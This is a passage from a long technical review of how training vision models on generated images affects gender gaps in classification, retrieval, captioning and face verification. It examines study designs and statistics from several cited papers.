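combined score = bias × (1 + α × Δ)

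Here α is a weight that the researcher chooses. In the paper's example, a model with a bias of 0.05 and a sensitivity of 10% is more reliably unbiased than one with a bias of 0.03 and a sensitivity of 50%. The formula ranks them in that order only if α is above 2. With α = 1, the scores are 0.055 and 0.045, so the less stable model gets the lower, better score. Reporting bias and sensitivity separately avoids having to justify a choice of α.

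None of the models in this experiment was trained on generated images for this purpose, and the scores measured associations rather than accuracy. The percentages therefore don't carry over to a downstream gap, though the procedure does. A researcher can blur the backgrounds of the test photographs, test both classifiers again, and see whether the excess gap changes. If it does, the gap depends on something other than the people in the pictures. The direction of the change is hard to predict, because a confound helps whichever gender appears more often with the useful objects.

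Another check is to weight the test photographs so that women and men have the same mix of occupations, settings and image sizes. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) recommends such weighting, and also recommends stating explicitly what caused the groups' data to differ. It argues that without this statement, a comparison of groups may be invalid when the test set is a skewed selection of people.

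### The downstream model has no gender bias from pretraining

Researchers usually start with a pretrained vision model, which has already learned from a large collection of images, and train it further on their own data (finetuning). Any gender gap in the finetuned model may have come from the earlier collection.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, tested an extreme case. They pretrained one network to tell men from women in CelebA photographs, and three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces respectively. For each of 11 other attributes, they then finetuned all four networks on 1,024 real images and compared how often each network wrongly reported the attribute in women and in men. The gender-trained network had the largest gender gap for four of the 11 attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes).

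More finetuning data removed the difference. About 512 images were enough for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes. A network without pretraining was fairer than the pretrained ones when data were scarce, but also less accurate.

Using the same pretrained model for the baseline puts its bias on both sides of the subtraction, but the bias probably does not cancel completely. If models learn less from generated images than from real ones, finetuning on generated images may leave more of the pretrained bias in place. This extra bias would shift the excess gap towards whichever gender the pretraining favoured and would look like an effect of the generator. This is an inference, because Wang and Russakovsky finetuned only on real images.

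Repeating the comparison with a different pretrained model, and again with a model trained from scratch, can show whether the gap was inherited from pretraining. Adding more finetuning images can also show this, because an inherited gap should shrink as the number of images grows.

### The baseline matches in size, captions, labels and training

The baseline training set should differ from the generated one only in the source of its images. The most obvious mistake is to use sets of different sizes. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) describes an earlier chest X-ray experiment in which a model trained only on synthetic images matched one trained on real images, but used twice as many images. A generated set that is too large probably hides part of a gender gap, because extra examples tend to help most where there were few, while one that is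 too small would exaggerate the gap.

The captions and labels can also differ between the real and generated sets, which is harder to notice. If the real photographs have careless labels from the web and the generated images come from clean prompts, the generated set has an advantage unrelated to how it depicts people. If the careless labels affect women more often, this advantage would reduce the excess gap. Chen and colleagues avoided this mismatch by keeping the captions fixed.

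In a mixed training set, the proportion of generated images must also be the same for women and men. *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (2024) found that when generated images were added to a real collection to balance the groups, models learned to use traces of the generation process as a clue to gender. One captioning model tended to describe people as women in test images that a generator had partly repainted. Models trained only on synthetic images did not do this, because the traces were equally common in every group.

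Two checks catch most of these mistakes. One is to train the baseline on training sets of several sizes, which shows how much of a gap the number of images alone can explain. The other is to tabulate, for each gender, the number of images, the share that are generated and the share labeled correctly.

### Moving from generated to real images costs both groups the same

Training a classifier on generated images and testing it on photographs introduces a change of style, which Adamkiewicz and colleagues showed to be severe. Their classifier trained on Qwen-Image pictures correctly classified 97.9% of new Qwen-Image pictures but only 9.9% of real ones. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the figures were 79.6% and 45.5%.

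This loss may be larger for women because generated women look less like real ones, which is the low fidelity that the method is supposed to detect. But the loss can be unequal for other reasons. For example, the test photographs of women might be snapshots while those of men are glossy portraits, which are closer to the generator's usual style, and the gap would then reverse if the styles were swapped.

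Technical losses can also affect women and men unequally. Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image and decode it at the end. Adamkiewicz and colleagues compressed and decoded real photographs, without generating anything, and trained classifiers on the results. Accuracy fell from 73.0% to about 70%. When they kept only the fine detail in the images, accuracy fell from 51.6% to about 37%. If a task depends on finer detail for women than for men, this loss alone would widen the gap. They did not study gender, but their procedure would serve as a control. Compressing and decoding the real training photographs, then retraining, would show how much of the excess gap appears without any generated images.

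A second control is to test the classifier on new generated images of women and men. If it were equally accurate for both on those images but not on photographs, the problem would lie in the move from generated images to photographs. Watanabe and colleagues found that performance on real and generated images can match for one characteristic but not for another. As the number of images grew, their skin-lesion classifiers performed increasingly alike on real and generated images of each sex, but the results for age did not fully converge.

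### The result holds for more than one architecture and task

A gap that appears with only one kind of network may be due more to that network than to the images. Hirota and colleagues found large differences between models on the same photographs. With the weakest blur on COCO-gender, one question-answering model's score changed by 6% and another's by 175%.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues repeated their comparison with four classifier architectures and two further tasks, detecting objects and outlining them. Performance still broadly declined with newer generators, but the ranking of individual generators sometimes changed. Images from Lumina 2 produced a better classifier than images from Flux-dev (24.7% against 19.3%) but a slightly worse object detector (6.1 against 6.5 in average precision). Small differences between gender gaps warrant at least as much caution. Chen and colleagues also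 found that different bias measures followed different trends when they replaced real images with generated ones.

When only one model is tested, the choice of model can raise or lower the measured gap. Researchers can check for this by choosing at least two unrelated architectures and two tasks in advance and reporting all the results. A gap that appears on only one task can still come from the generator. For example, a generator that tends to show men with tools could harm an occupation classifier without affecting a smile detector.

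### The prompts test the bias in question

Generators differ widely in the proportions of men and women they produce when a prompt doesn't specify gender. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) compared two generators on the same four neutral prompts. Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced fewer than 15% men for every prompt, while GPT Image 1.5 produced mostly men. Classifiers trained on the two sets would learn from very different numbers of women.

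Captions written for real photographs often name a gender. When images are generated from such captions, the downstream gap hardly reflects which gender the generator draws when the prompt leaves it open, so the gap may be close to zero even for a generator that almost always draws one gender by default. This is an inference from how the prompts work, and none of these studies tests it by training a downstream model on images from both kinds of prompt. It is consistent with the reasoning of Seshadri and colleagues, who left explicit gender out of their prompts to avoid skewing the images, and of Chakraborty and colleagues, who point out that once the prompt names a gender, the generator makes no choice of gender to count. Gendered captions instead test whether the generator depicts women and men differently, which it may still do.

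The source of the prompts also matters because captions can carry over bias from the images they describe. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) trained a classifier to recognise which collection an image came from. This still worked after the researchers replaced the photographs with images generated from short captions of them, so the captions had preserved some of the differences between the collections. If the captions in one collection mostly place women in kitchens, any generator that follows them will do the same. The resulting gap comes from the captions, and a baseline trained on the original photographs will share much of it.

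The effect of prompt wording varies by generator. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) compared six open models on hospital professions. Changing the wording had almost no effect on the share of women in Qwen-Image's images, but a strong effect for FLUX.1-dev and two versions of Stable Diffusion. A gap measured with one template may therefore persist under other wordings for some generators but not for others.

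The researcher can start by counting how many prompts name a gender. A stronger check is to run the experiment twice, once with neutral prompts and once with prompts that request women and men equally. The difference between the two gaps is a rough estimate of how much the generator's default contributes to the gap.

### Which comparison isolates the generator?

The most direct comparison uses two generators and keeps everything else the same. Both receive the same prompts and produce the same number of images. The researcher trains the same downstream model in the same way on each set of images and tests both trained models on the same photographs. If the sources of the gap contribute additively, the difference between the two gaps is due to the generators, because the other contributions cancel.

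Adamkiewicz and colleagues used this design with their thirteen generators. Each generator produced 500 images for each of 200 categories, and a real set of the same size served as the baseline. Models trained on real images reached 73.0% accuracy, while those trained on generated images ranged from 9.9% to 45.5%. The categories were mostly objects and animals, so the results are not broken down by gender. *Newer Is Not Fairer* gave four versions of Stable Diffusion the same prompts for 20 occupations and counted men and women in the images, but did not train a downstream model. Combining the two designs would give the comparison needed to attribute a gender gap to the generator. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment, which used only Stable Diffusion, may have missed what other generators would show.

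Even this comparison can give two answers. In the following invented example, each number is a downstream gap in percentage points.

| Prompts | Generator A | Generator B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men requested equally | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Gender left open | 5 | 11 | 6 |

Generator B adds six points to the gap or none, depending on the prompts. A generator's share of the gap can therefore be stated only for a particular set of prompts, test set and downstream model.

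Comparing two generators also misses any fault they share. All four generators in the study by Chakraborty and colleagues tended to show men at work and women posing, so much of the effect on a classifier could cancel. The generators differed in which occupations were worst, with correlations of only 0.04 to 0.45 between their rankings, so a fault found in one generator for a particular occupation can't be assumed in another. The real-data baseline is still necessary for finding faults that generators share, and the second generator is necessary for finding faults specific to one of them.

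### Does the cause matter to someone who uses the images?

A company that trains a photo-search tool on generated images might object that the cause of the gap doesn't matter. If its tool works less well for women, the women who use it are worse off whether the captions, the pretrained model or the generator is responsible.

This is right as a claim about harm, and it needs far less evidence. The company has to know the whole downstream gap, measured on photographs like those its customers will search, which is 9 points in the worked example. The 6 points that would have been there with real training images affect customers just as much as the 3 that came with the generated ones. An excess gap of zero would show only that real images of the same number and kind would have been no better, not that the tool is fair.

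The causal claim is needed to decide what to change or to publicly criticize a particular generator. Switching generators will do little if the captions rarely mention women, and rewriting the captions will do little if the bias came with the pretrained model. The generator can account for at most roughly 3 of the 9 points, unless it masks a gap that the other parts would have produced. Even those 3 points can be attributed to it only to the extent that the seven assumptions hold.

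## What happens to retrieval and captioning when generated images replace real ones?

Chen and colleagues published their replacement experiment in 2024 at CVPR, a computer vision conference. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a generator from 2022, so their results describe one old model. Their experiment is still the fullest test of what happens to gender gaps as generated images gradually replace real ones.

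They began with CC3M, a collection of web images captioned with the text that websites had attached to them. Many links had expired, which left 2,772,289 images. They replaced randomly chosen images with ones generated from the same captions, raising the share replaced from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. They trained OpenCLIP, an open-source variant of CLIP, on each version three times with different random seeds and averaged the scores. For captioning, they did the same with COCO, a smaller collection of everyday photographs with captions that people wrote for the purpose.

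In their notation, a training set with replacement rate α is

D(α) = { x ~ (1 − α) · p_I(x) + α · p_G(x) }

where p_I is the distribution of real images and p_G the distribution of generated ones. The second comes from the captions:

p_G(x) = Σ_y p(x | y) · p_T(y)

Here p_T(y) is how often caption y occurs, and p(x | y) is how likely the generator is to produce image x from y.

The experiment simulates a future internet only if, as Chen and colleagues explicitly assume, people want to generate images like those already online and their prompts resemble website captions. The second assumption looks doubtful, since people often fill prompts with words about style and quality. If it is wrong, the experiment still fairly tests the effect of replacing images in a captioned dataset, but it predicts less reliably what web scraping will produce.

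### Does the retrieval gap narrow?

Chen and colleagues measured retrieval on two sets of real photographs with gender labels, the CC3M validation set and the COCO validation set. The CC3M labels come from PHASE, which *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) introduced. The table gives R@5 in percent, and each gap is the men's score minus the women's.

| Images replaced | CC3M, men | CC3M, women | Gap | COCO, men | COCO, women | Gap |
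|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.9 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 9.2 | 10.3 | −1.1 |
| 20% | 8.1 | 7.2 | 0.9 | 9.6 | 11.5 | −1.9 |
| 40% | 7.1 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 9.3 | 11.1 | −1.8 |
| 60% | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 9.9 | 11.7 | −1.8 |
| 80% | 6.6 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 10.0 | 12.2 | −2.2 |
| 100% | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 10.2 | −0.6 |

The gap closed on CC3M. Chen and colleagues describe this result inconsistently. In their text, they list it both among the cases of consistent mitigation and among those with no clear trend, while in the caption of their graph they call it mitigation. The values in the table favour mitigation, with one reversal at 80% replacement. The change is less steady for R@10, where the gap rose from 1.1 to 1.6 points at 20% replacement before ending at 0.4.

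The gap in recall between women and men was zero at both 60% and 100% replacement, but only the 60% model did better than the one trained on real images. Its recall was 1.4 points higher for women and 0.2 higher for men, whereas at 100% replacement recall was 0.6 points lower for women and 1.8 lower for men.

On COCO, the same models found images of women more often than images of men at every replacement rate. Chen and colleagues see no clear trend there, which is right if only the size of the gap matters and not its direction. When the direction is included, the COCO results resemble those on CC3M. From 20% to 80% replacement, the excess gap is negative on both test sets, between −0.3 and −1.2 points on CC3M and between −0.7 and −1.1 on COCO. Generated images therefore shifted retrieval in women's favour, narrowing the gap on CC3M, where it favoured men, and widening it on COCO. The direction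 of the shift differs only at full replacement, where the excess gap is −1.2 on CC3M and +0.5 on COCO.

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. *From Global to Local* (2025), a study of how bias carries over from CLIP to later tasks, reports that the PHASE labels cover 4,614 images of the CC3M validation set. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, annotators labelled 63.6% of the people in the wider PHASE collection as men and 35.1% as women. If the validation images divide the same way, about 2,900 show men and 1,600 show women. The 95% interval around the initial gap of 1.2 points is then between ±0.8, if the three training runs succeed on unrelated images, and ±1.5, if they all succeed on the same ones. For the change in the gap between 0% and 100% generated images, the interval is between ±1.1 and ±2.0, if the models trained on real and on generated images also succeed on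 unrelated photographs. Chen and colleagues do not report the spread across their three runs, so the size of the training noise is unknown.

Low recall is another reason for caution. In more than 90% of CC3M searches, the right image is not among the first five results, which leaves little room for a large gap. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the training set, which is about 130 times smaller than the original CLIP's. They also describe general retrieval as roughly constant across replacement rates, which is true up to 80%. With only generated images, however, R@5 on the standard COCO test was 14.4%, compared with 17.1% with real images.

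The gaps between other groups in the CC3M results did not follow the same pattern as the gender gap. The difference between the best and worst age group grew from 2.9 points to 6.0 at 80% replacement and then fell to 4.9. Most of the growth came from adults, whose recall dropped from 6.3% to 4.2% by the end, while recall for older people finished where it started. The gap between lighter and darker skin moved between 1.3 and 2.2 points without a trend. The test could hardly have shown a trend for some ethnic groups. The validation set has only 16 images of Middle Eastern people, so one extra success in one of the three runs raises their average recall by 2.1 points.

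### How the model arranges faces

Chen and colleagues also examined OpenCLIP without giving it a task. A CLIP-like model converts each image or text into an embedding, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space shared by images and text. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. The test images came from FairFace, a collection of 108,501 faces balanced by race.

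**Self-similarity** is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of different images from one group:

SS = (sum of the similarities of all ordered pairs) ÷ (n² − n)

where n is the number of images in the group. Training pushes images with different captions apart. A group with many varied training images should therefore spread out, while a group with few should stay bunched together and score higher. To compare models, Chen and colleagues divide each group's score by the average across groups and subtract 1. (Their printed formula divides by the number of images in the group, but their results only make sense if they divided by the number of groups.)

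With two groups, the normalised scores are equal and opposite, so the score for women is enough. It was +0.210 after training on real images and +0.099 after training only on generated ones, which means the model came to spread women's faces almost as widely as men's. At 20% replacement, however, the score was +0.671, more than three times the starting value, and the decline was steady only from 40% onward. Chen and colleagues leave out this rise when they call the change a consistent reduction. The outlier may come from the normalisation, because dividing by an average similarity close to zero can greatly enlarge a small difference, but they don't publish the raw similarities needed to check this.

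**Person preference** compares each face with a neutral description, such as "a photo of a person", and one that names the group, such as "a photo of a woman". The score is the share of the group's images that lie closer to the neutral description. If the score is higher for men than for women, the model treats men more as the default.

The model trained on real images scored 0.646 for men and 0.660 for women. As generated images replaced real ones, both scores rose steeply, and which group scored higher changed several times. Women were ahead by 0.072 at 20% replacement, and men by 0.025 at 40%. At 100%, both scores were 1.000 because the model ranked "person" higher for practically every face. The measure had reached its maximum and could not show a difference, so the zero gap is not evidence of equal treatment. For ethnicity, the scores fell below 0.2, meaning the model usually ranked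 the description that named the group higher. Chen and colleagues suspect that Stable Diffusion's difficulty with faces caused these swings.

### Captioning

For captioning, Chen and colleagues trained two models on COCO. One, ClipCap, builds on an existing CLIP model. The other, which they call Transformer, combines a standard image encoder with a standard text decoder. They report two gender measures.

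The first is leakage, abbreviated LIC, which records how much the rest of a caption gives away about gender. The researchers mask words such as "woman" and "his", then train a text classifier to guess the gender of the person in the photograph from what remains. A caption about a skateboard might lead it to guess a man. Each correct guess counts for the classifier's confidence in it, and each wrong guess counts for zero:

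leakage of a set of captions = (sum of the confidences of correct guesses) ÷ (number of captions)

If the guesses for three captions were correct at 0.9, correct at 0.6 and wrong, the leakage would be 0.5. LIC is the leakage of the model's captions minus the leakage of the human-written captions. A positive value means the model's captions use gendered details more than the human-written ones do.

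The second measure, gender misprediction, is the share of generated captions that contain a word for the wrong gender.

| Images replaced | ClipCap, LIC | ClipCap, errors (%) | Transformer, LIC | Transformer, errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 11.0 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 4.7 | 7.6 | 12.1 |
| 40% | 5.1 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 14.6 |
| 60% | 3.9 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| 80% | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 11.1 |
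| 100% | 3.5 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 13.2 |

Chen and colleagues draw no conclusion about gender from these numbers, which don't seem to support one. The Transformer's leakage more than doubled when a fifth of the images were replaced, then fell at every later step and ended below its starting value. Its gender errors rose and fell but ended higher, so with all images replaced, the Transformer was less biased by one measure and less accurate about gender by the other. ClipCap's leakage barely changed and its errors fell slightly, possibly because it gets much of its visual knowledge from the existing CLIP model, which was not trained on these generated images.

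The clearest trend in captioning is in skin-tone leakage, which rose from 1.1 to 3.1 for ClipCap. Chen and colleagues suggest this increase may come from Stable Diffusion exaggerating the settings in which COCO shows lighter- and darker-skinned people. The Transformer's skin-tone leakage started and ended at 2.2.

Neither gender measure gives separate scores for women and men, so neither is a downstream gap in the usual sense. ClipCap's errors could have fallen by 2 points for men and stayed the same for women, and the table would look much the same.

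Caption quality also fell sharply when replacement rose from 80% to 100%. ClipCap's CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption's wording matches human captions, slipped from 105.0 to 102.4 as replacement reached 80%, then dropped to 84.6 at 100%. The Transformer's score dropped from 87.7 to 70.3 in the same final step. Vaguer captions mention fewer objects such as skateboards and handbags, so worse captions may explain some of the Transformer's final drop in leakage.

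One quality score, CLIPScore, moved the other way, rising from 76.4 to 78.3 for ClipCap. CLIPScore uses CLIP to measure how well a caption fits its image. Chen and colleagues suspect the score rose because Stable Diffusion uses CLIP to encode prompts and ClipCap uses it to encode images, which makes generated pairs unusually easy for ClipCap to learn. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) supports their suspicion. It found that CLIP gave generated images scores comparable to or higher than those of real ones on average, even though models trained on the generated images performed worse. The rise in CLIPScore is therefore poor evidence that ClipCap's captions improved.

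### Why did the gaps not grow?

Bias mostly did not build up, although Chen and colleagues had expected it to because Stable Diffusion is known to produce biased images. They suggest that the real datasets may already have been biased in the same way, so the replacements made little difference, or that the generated faces may have been too badly formed for the models to learn much about gender from them.

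The existing-bias explanation has good circumstantial support. Chen and colleagues cite 7,466 images of men and 3,314 of women in the COCO validation set. CC3M also has more men than women, and it contains stereotypes. Where annotators in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* labelled an activity, they chose "posing" for 42.8% of women and 21% of men, and "sports" for 5.1% of women and 26.9% of men. A generator that shows women posing is repeating a pattern already present in web images.

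The generator's training data probably resemble CC3M too. Stable Diffusion was trained on images from the LAION web collections. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) compared an early LAION collection with CC12M, a larger dataset related to CC3M, by labelling 12.4 million people detected in CC12M. The mix of perceived gender and race was similar in both, apart from minor differences.

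But similar bias in both sets of images should leave the gaps unchanged, so it does not explain why the CC3M gender gap closed or the age gap grew. The similarity is also an assumption, because nobody counted the women and men in Chen and colleagues' generated images. Many captions name a gender, which would keep the two sets similar even if the generator's defaults for captions that name none were quite different.

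A more specific possible explanation is that Stable Diffusion 1.5 often blurred faces in images of several people, as Chen and colleagues noticed. If age and gender are hard to make out, a model trained on the images might not learn to use them.

Blurring faces does not remove all gender cues from a picture, however. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to predict perceived gender from COCO photographs with parts hidden. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen woman and man in the right order, so guessing scores 50%.

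| What the classifier could see | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 93.4% |
| The person, without the background | 92.7% |
| The person's outline only | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| The positions of the joints | 64.8% |
| The average colour of the photograph | 58.0% |

A picture with a smeared face still shows the hair, clothes, body and background, so a model trained on it still has many gender cues. The fall from 93.4% to 70.8% shows that much of the information comes from the person, and a good part of that may well come from the face. Meister and colleagues did not blur faces alone, so their figures limit the explanation but don't refute it.

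The results only partly fit the explanation that models stopped learning about gender and age, which should have shrunk both kinds of gap towards zero. In the self-similarity scores, the spread between age groups fell by about two thirds and the difference between women and men roughly halved. In retrieval, however, the gender gap on COCO moved away from zero as replacement rose to 80%, and the age gap on CC3M widened.

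A modified version could explain the shift towards women. Stable Diffusion may have blurred men's faces more often because men more often appear small and in action, as in sports scenes. In COCO, Meister and colleagues found that the poses their classifier rated most male were smaller and in motion, while those it rated most female were larger and standing still. If men's faces were blurred more often, generated images would be worse training material for men in particular. This is speculation, but it would be easy to check by counting blurred faces of each gender. Chen and colleagues show examples of blurred faces but give no count. A stronger test would be to blur the faces in the real photographs at the same rate and retrain. If the gap narrows without any generated images, the blurred faces are the likely cause.

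### Which explanation would survive a better generator?

Blurred faces are a defect of a particular model, and Chen and colleagues warn against relying on a flaw that later generators may not have. If blurred faces narrowed the gap on CC3M, sharp faces should widen it again, and a developer who is reassured by the 2024 result would be wrong about current models.

The existing-bias explanation is more likely to hold for newer generators, because they still learn largely from web images. *Newer Is Not Fairer* counted men in 76.4% of 8,000 images of occupations from four versions of Stable Diffusion, and SDXL favoured men more than the earlier version 1.5 did. A generator with this bias would add little bias that CC3M doesn't already have. Gemini Flash 2.5 Image would be a better test, because it produced few men for the neutral prompts in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*. If the gaps stayed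 stable because the generated images resembled the dataset, replacing CC3M's images with Gemini's should change the gaps, at least where the captions don't specify gender.

Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment with a generator from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024), which took 606,041 CC3M images that contain people and repainted only the people, once as men and once as women. It then trained CLIP models on versions of CC3M in which these pairs replaced half or all of the images of people. This design tests a remedy for bias, because it keeps the original backgrounds and balances the genders. A repeat of Chen and colleagues' experiment would have to let the generator determine both the backgrounds and the genders.

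A repeat would also need to report overall performance, since a gap could shrink simply because a modern generator's images train a poor retrieval model. CC3M's captions are short, and in experiments by Adamkiewicz and colleagues, classifiers trained on images generated from short prompts performed worse when the images came from newer generators.

### Generated examples in a model's context

A more recent experiment, in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026), used better generators but trained no models. The models tested accept both images and text. Before such a model captions a photograph, the user can give it a few other photographs with finished captions. The model then follows the pattern of these examples without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Generated images used as examples can therefore affect how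 a model treats women and men even if it never trains on them.

The test set had 1,065 COCO photographs of women and 1,065 of men, each showing one person. The researchers gave the model two to eight captioned examples before each photograph and counted an error when its caption used a word for the wrong gender, or words for both. When all the examples showed one gender, models usually made more errors on the other. With eight examples of men, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-vision got the gender wrong for 0.38% of men and 2.25% of women. With eight examples of women, the rates were 2.93% and 0.79%. The effect was far larger when the model had to choose between "his" and "her" in sentences about two people at work. Qwen-VL chose wrongly for 85.5% of the women when given only examples of men, compared with 9.7% when given examples of women. The effect did not appear when models answered ordinary questions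 about a picture.

Xiang and colleagues then replaced the example photographs with images from two generators released in 2024, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. They kept the captions, which all named a gender, and tested four models with examples of only men or only women. Phi-3.5-vision with eight examples of women improved the most. The gaps below are women's error rate minus men's.

| Example images | Captions that name a gender | Errors, men | Errors, women | Gap | Gap among captions that name a gender |
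|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 91.9% | 2.93% | 0.79% | −2.14 | −2.53 |
| FLUX | 88.9% | 2.05% | 0.75% | −1.30 | −1.63 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 88.9% | 2.25% | 0.69% | −1.56 | −1.94 |

The gap shrank with both generators, but the model also named a gender less often. That rate changed more in other models. With eight examples of men, MiniCPM-o named a gender in 89.5% of its captions when the examples were real images and 81.9% when they came from FLUX. Idefics3 was the only model whose rate hardly changed.

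The result is hard to interpret because the researchers count a caption that says "person" as correct, since it cannot get the gender wrong. Suppose a model captions 1,000 photographs of women, names a gender in 900 and is wrong in 18. Its error rate is 1.8%. If it names a gender in only 450 and is wrong in 9, the rate falls to 0.9%, although the model is still wrong in 2% of the captions that name a gender. The gap in error rates between women and men can halve in the same way.

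In the study, Phi-3.5-vision misdescribed one woman out of 1,065 and no men when given no examples. That looks nearly perfect, but the model named a gender in only 21% of its captions.

Xiang and colleagues correct for this by recomputing the gap from only the captions that name a gender. In the invented case, the corrected gap is 2% both times, so the false improvement disappears. In the real results, most of the improvement in the table remains. The results include 32 comparisons with real images, covering four models, two generators, both genders of example, and two numbers of examples (four and eight). The corrected gap was smaller with generated images in 24 comparisons, larger in six and unchanged in two. The direction is fairly consistent, but 15 of the 24 reductions were at most 0.2 percentage points, which is about two photographs of one gender. Even the largest reduction, for Phi-3.5-vision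 with FLUX, is modest compared with the variation between draws of examples. Before the correction, that gap was 2.14 ± 1.13 points with real images and 1.30 ± 0.81 with generated ones.

The correction does not remove every effect of caution, because the model may write "person" instead of naming a gender mainly when the photograph is hard. Suppose that 100 difficult photographs account for 10 of the 18 errors in the 900 captions. If the generated examples lead the model to write "person" for those 100, it makes 8 errors in the remaining 800 captions. Its corrected error rate falls from 2% to 1%, even though it is no better at recognising gender. To rule this out, the researchers could compare only photographs for which the model names a gender both with real examples and with generated ones, or force it to choose a gender, as they did with real examples in the "his" or "her" task.

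The same doubt applies to the captioning results of Chen and colleagues, who did not report how often their models named a gender. ClipCap's errors fell from 5.0% to 4.1% of all captions when it was trained on generated images instead of real ones. A drop in how often it named a gender, from 90% of captions to 74%, would account for the whole improvement.

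## Do face verification models trained on generated faces have a larger gender gap?

Face verification models check whether two photographs show the same person, as an automatic passport gate does. Unlike retrieval and captioning models, they learn from images without captions. Three studies compared how well these models work for women and men after training on generated faces. One found a smaller gender gap than after training on real faces, another found a slightly larger gap, and in the third the result depended on the test photographs.

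### How researchers score verification

A face verification model turns each of two photographs into an embedding and accepts the pair as one person if the embeddings' similarity is above a threshold. A genuine pair shows the same person twice, and an impostor pair shows two different people. The genuine accept rate (GAR) is the share of genuine pairs that the model accepts, and the false accept rate (FAR) is the share of impostor pairs that it accepts. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so researchers choose an FAR, say 1%, find the threshold that produces it, and report the GAR at that threshold.

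The downstream gap, men's GAR minus women's, is easy to misread when the same threshold applies to everyone. Suppose a model gives pairs of women higher similarities than pairs of men, whether or not the two photographs show the same person. At the threshold that accepts 1% of all impostor pairs, it might accept 1.5% of the women's and 0.5% of the men's. It would probably accept more of the women's genuine pairs too, so women would have the higher GAR even though a stranger could more easily pass as one of them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology compares both false accepts and false rejects across groups at one threshold, as *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) describes.

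Papers on face verification often summarise the differences between groups in one of two ways:

standard deviation = √(sum of (group's score − average score)² ÷ number of groups)

skewed error ratio = highest error rate of any group ÷ lowest error rate of any group

With only two groups, women and men, the standard deviation is half the absolute value of the gap. The skewed error ratio is the ratio of error rates from the worked example, but always with the larger rate as the numerator. Neither measure shows which gender the model performs worse on.

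### Why each invented person needs many images

Training a face verification model moves the embeddings of one person's photographs closer together and those of different people further apart. The model needs many photographs of each person, in different light and poses, to learn which differences to ignore. CASIA-WebFace, the usual training set of real faces, has 494,414 web photographs of 10,575 people. To replace it, a generator has to produce about fifty images of each of about ten thousand fictional people.

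According to *Vec2Face* (2024), this can go wrong in two ways. Different people can appear under one identity, or the same person can appear under several. Both give the model false labels. SynFace, a generated training set from 2021, blends pairs of identities to make its images more varied. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 generated face datasets, judges that a human viewer would be unlikely to take SynFace's images of one identity for the same person. By contrast, *VariFace* (2024) found that in many other generated sets the images of each identity were mostly very similar, which leaves the model little variation to learn from.

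Either fault could widen the gender gap if it affected women more, for instance if a generator kept a man's face recognisable from image to image more reliably than a woman's. None of the three studies measured either fault separately for women and men.

### A smaller gap after fine-tuning

Kotti, Vatsa and Singh (2022), in *On Biased Behavior of GANs for Face Verification*, fine-tuned the last two convolutional layers of two copies of a model pretrained on real faces. The baseline copy was trained on CMU Multi-PIE, which has more than 44,000 frontal photographs of 336 people under controlled lighting. The other was trained on about 10,000 images of 2,500 invented people from DiscoFaceGAN, a GAN that can vary a face's pose, lighting and expression. They tested both on Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW), which has equal numbers of women and men from four ethnic groups. The table gives the GAR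 in percent.

| FAR | Real, men | Real, women | Gap | Generated, men | Generated, women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 22.77 | 19.98 | 2.79 | 22.71 | 23.04 | −0.33 |
| 0.1% | 41.47 | 36.60 | 4.87 | 40.62 | 38.36 | 2.26 |
| 1% | 66.23 | 60.55 | 5.68 | 64.63 | 61.43 | 3.20 |
| 10% | 88.85 | 87.54 | 1.31 | 88.54 | 87.53 | 1.01 |

The gap was smaller with generated faces at every threshold. At an FAR of 1%, the excess gap was −2.48 points, because women gained 0.88 points and men lost 1.60. Kotti and colleagues conclude that the model fine-tuned on generated faces has no gender bias. This is an overstatement, because the model's acceptance rate for genuine pairs is still 3.2 points higher for men than for women.

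The results for ethnicity changed direction with the threshold. At the two strictest thresholds, the standard deviation across the four groups was larger with generated faces (8.82 against 7.04 at 0.01%, and 10.74 against 9.72 at 0.1%). At the looser ones it was smaller (8.51 against 9.74, and 3.38 against 4.50). The paper's claim that generated faces worsen racial bias therefore depends on the strict thresholds. Its explanation is that a high rate of false accepts hides the bias. (The 7.04 looks like an error, since the four rates in the same row give 6.19, but correcting it would only make the increase larger.)

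The baseline is a more serious problem. The Multi-PIE training set had about 235 people with about 130 images each, while the DiscoFaceGAN set had 2,000 people with about four each. Kotti and colleagues don't report how many of the people in either set were women, or how the model scored before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Multi-PIE may have widened the gender gap while fine-tuning on generated faces left it unchanged. The negative excess gap would then reflect a poor baseline rather than good generated images.

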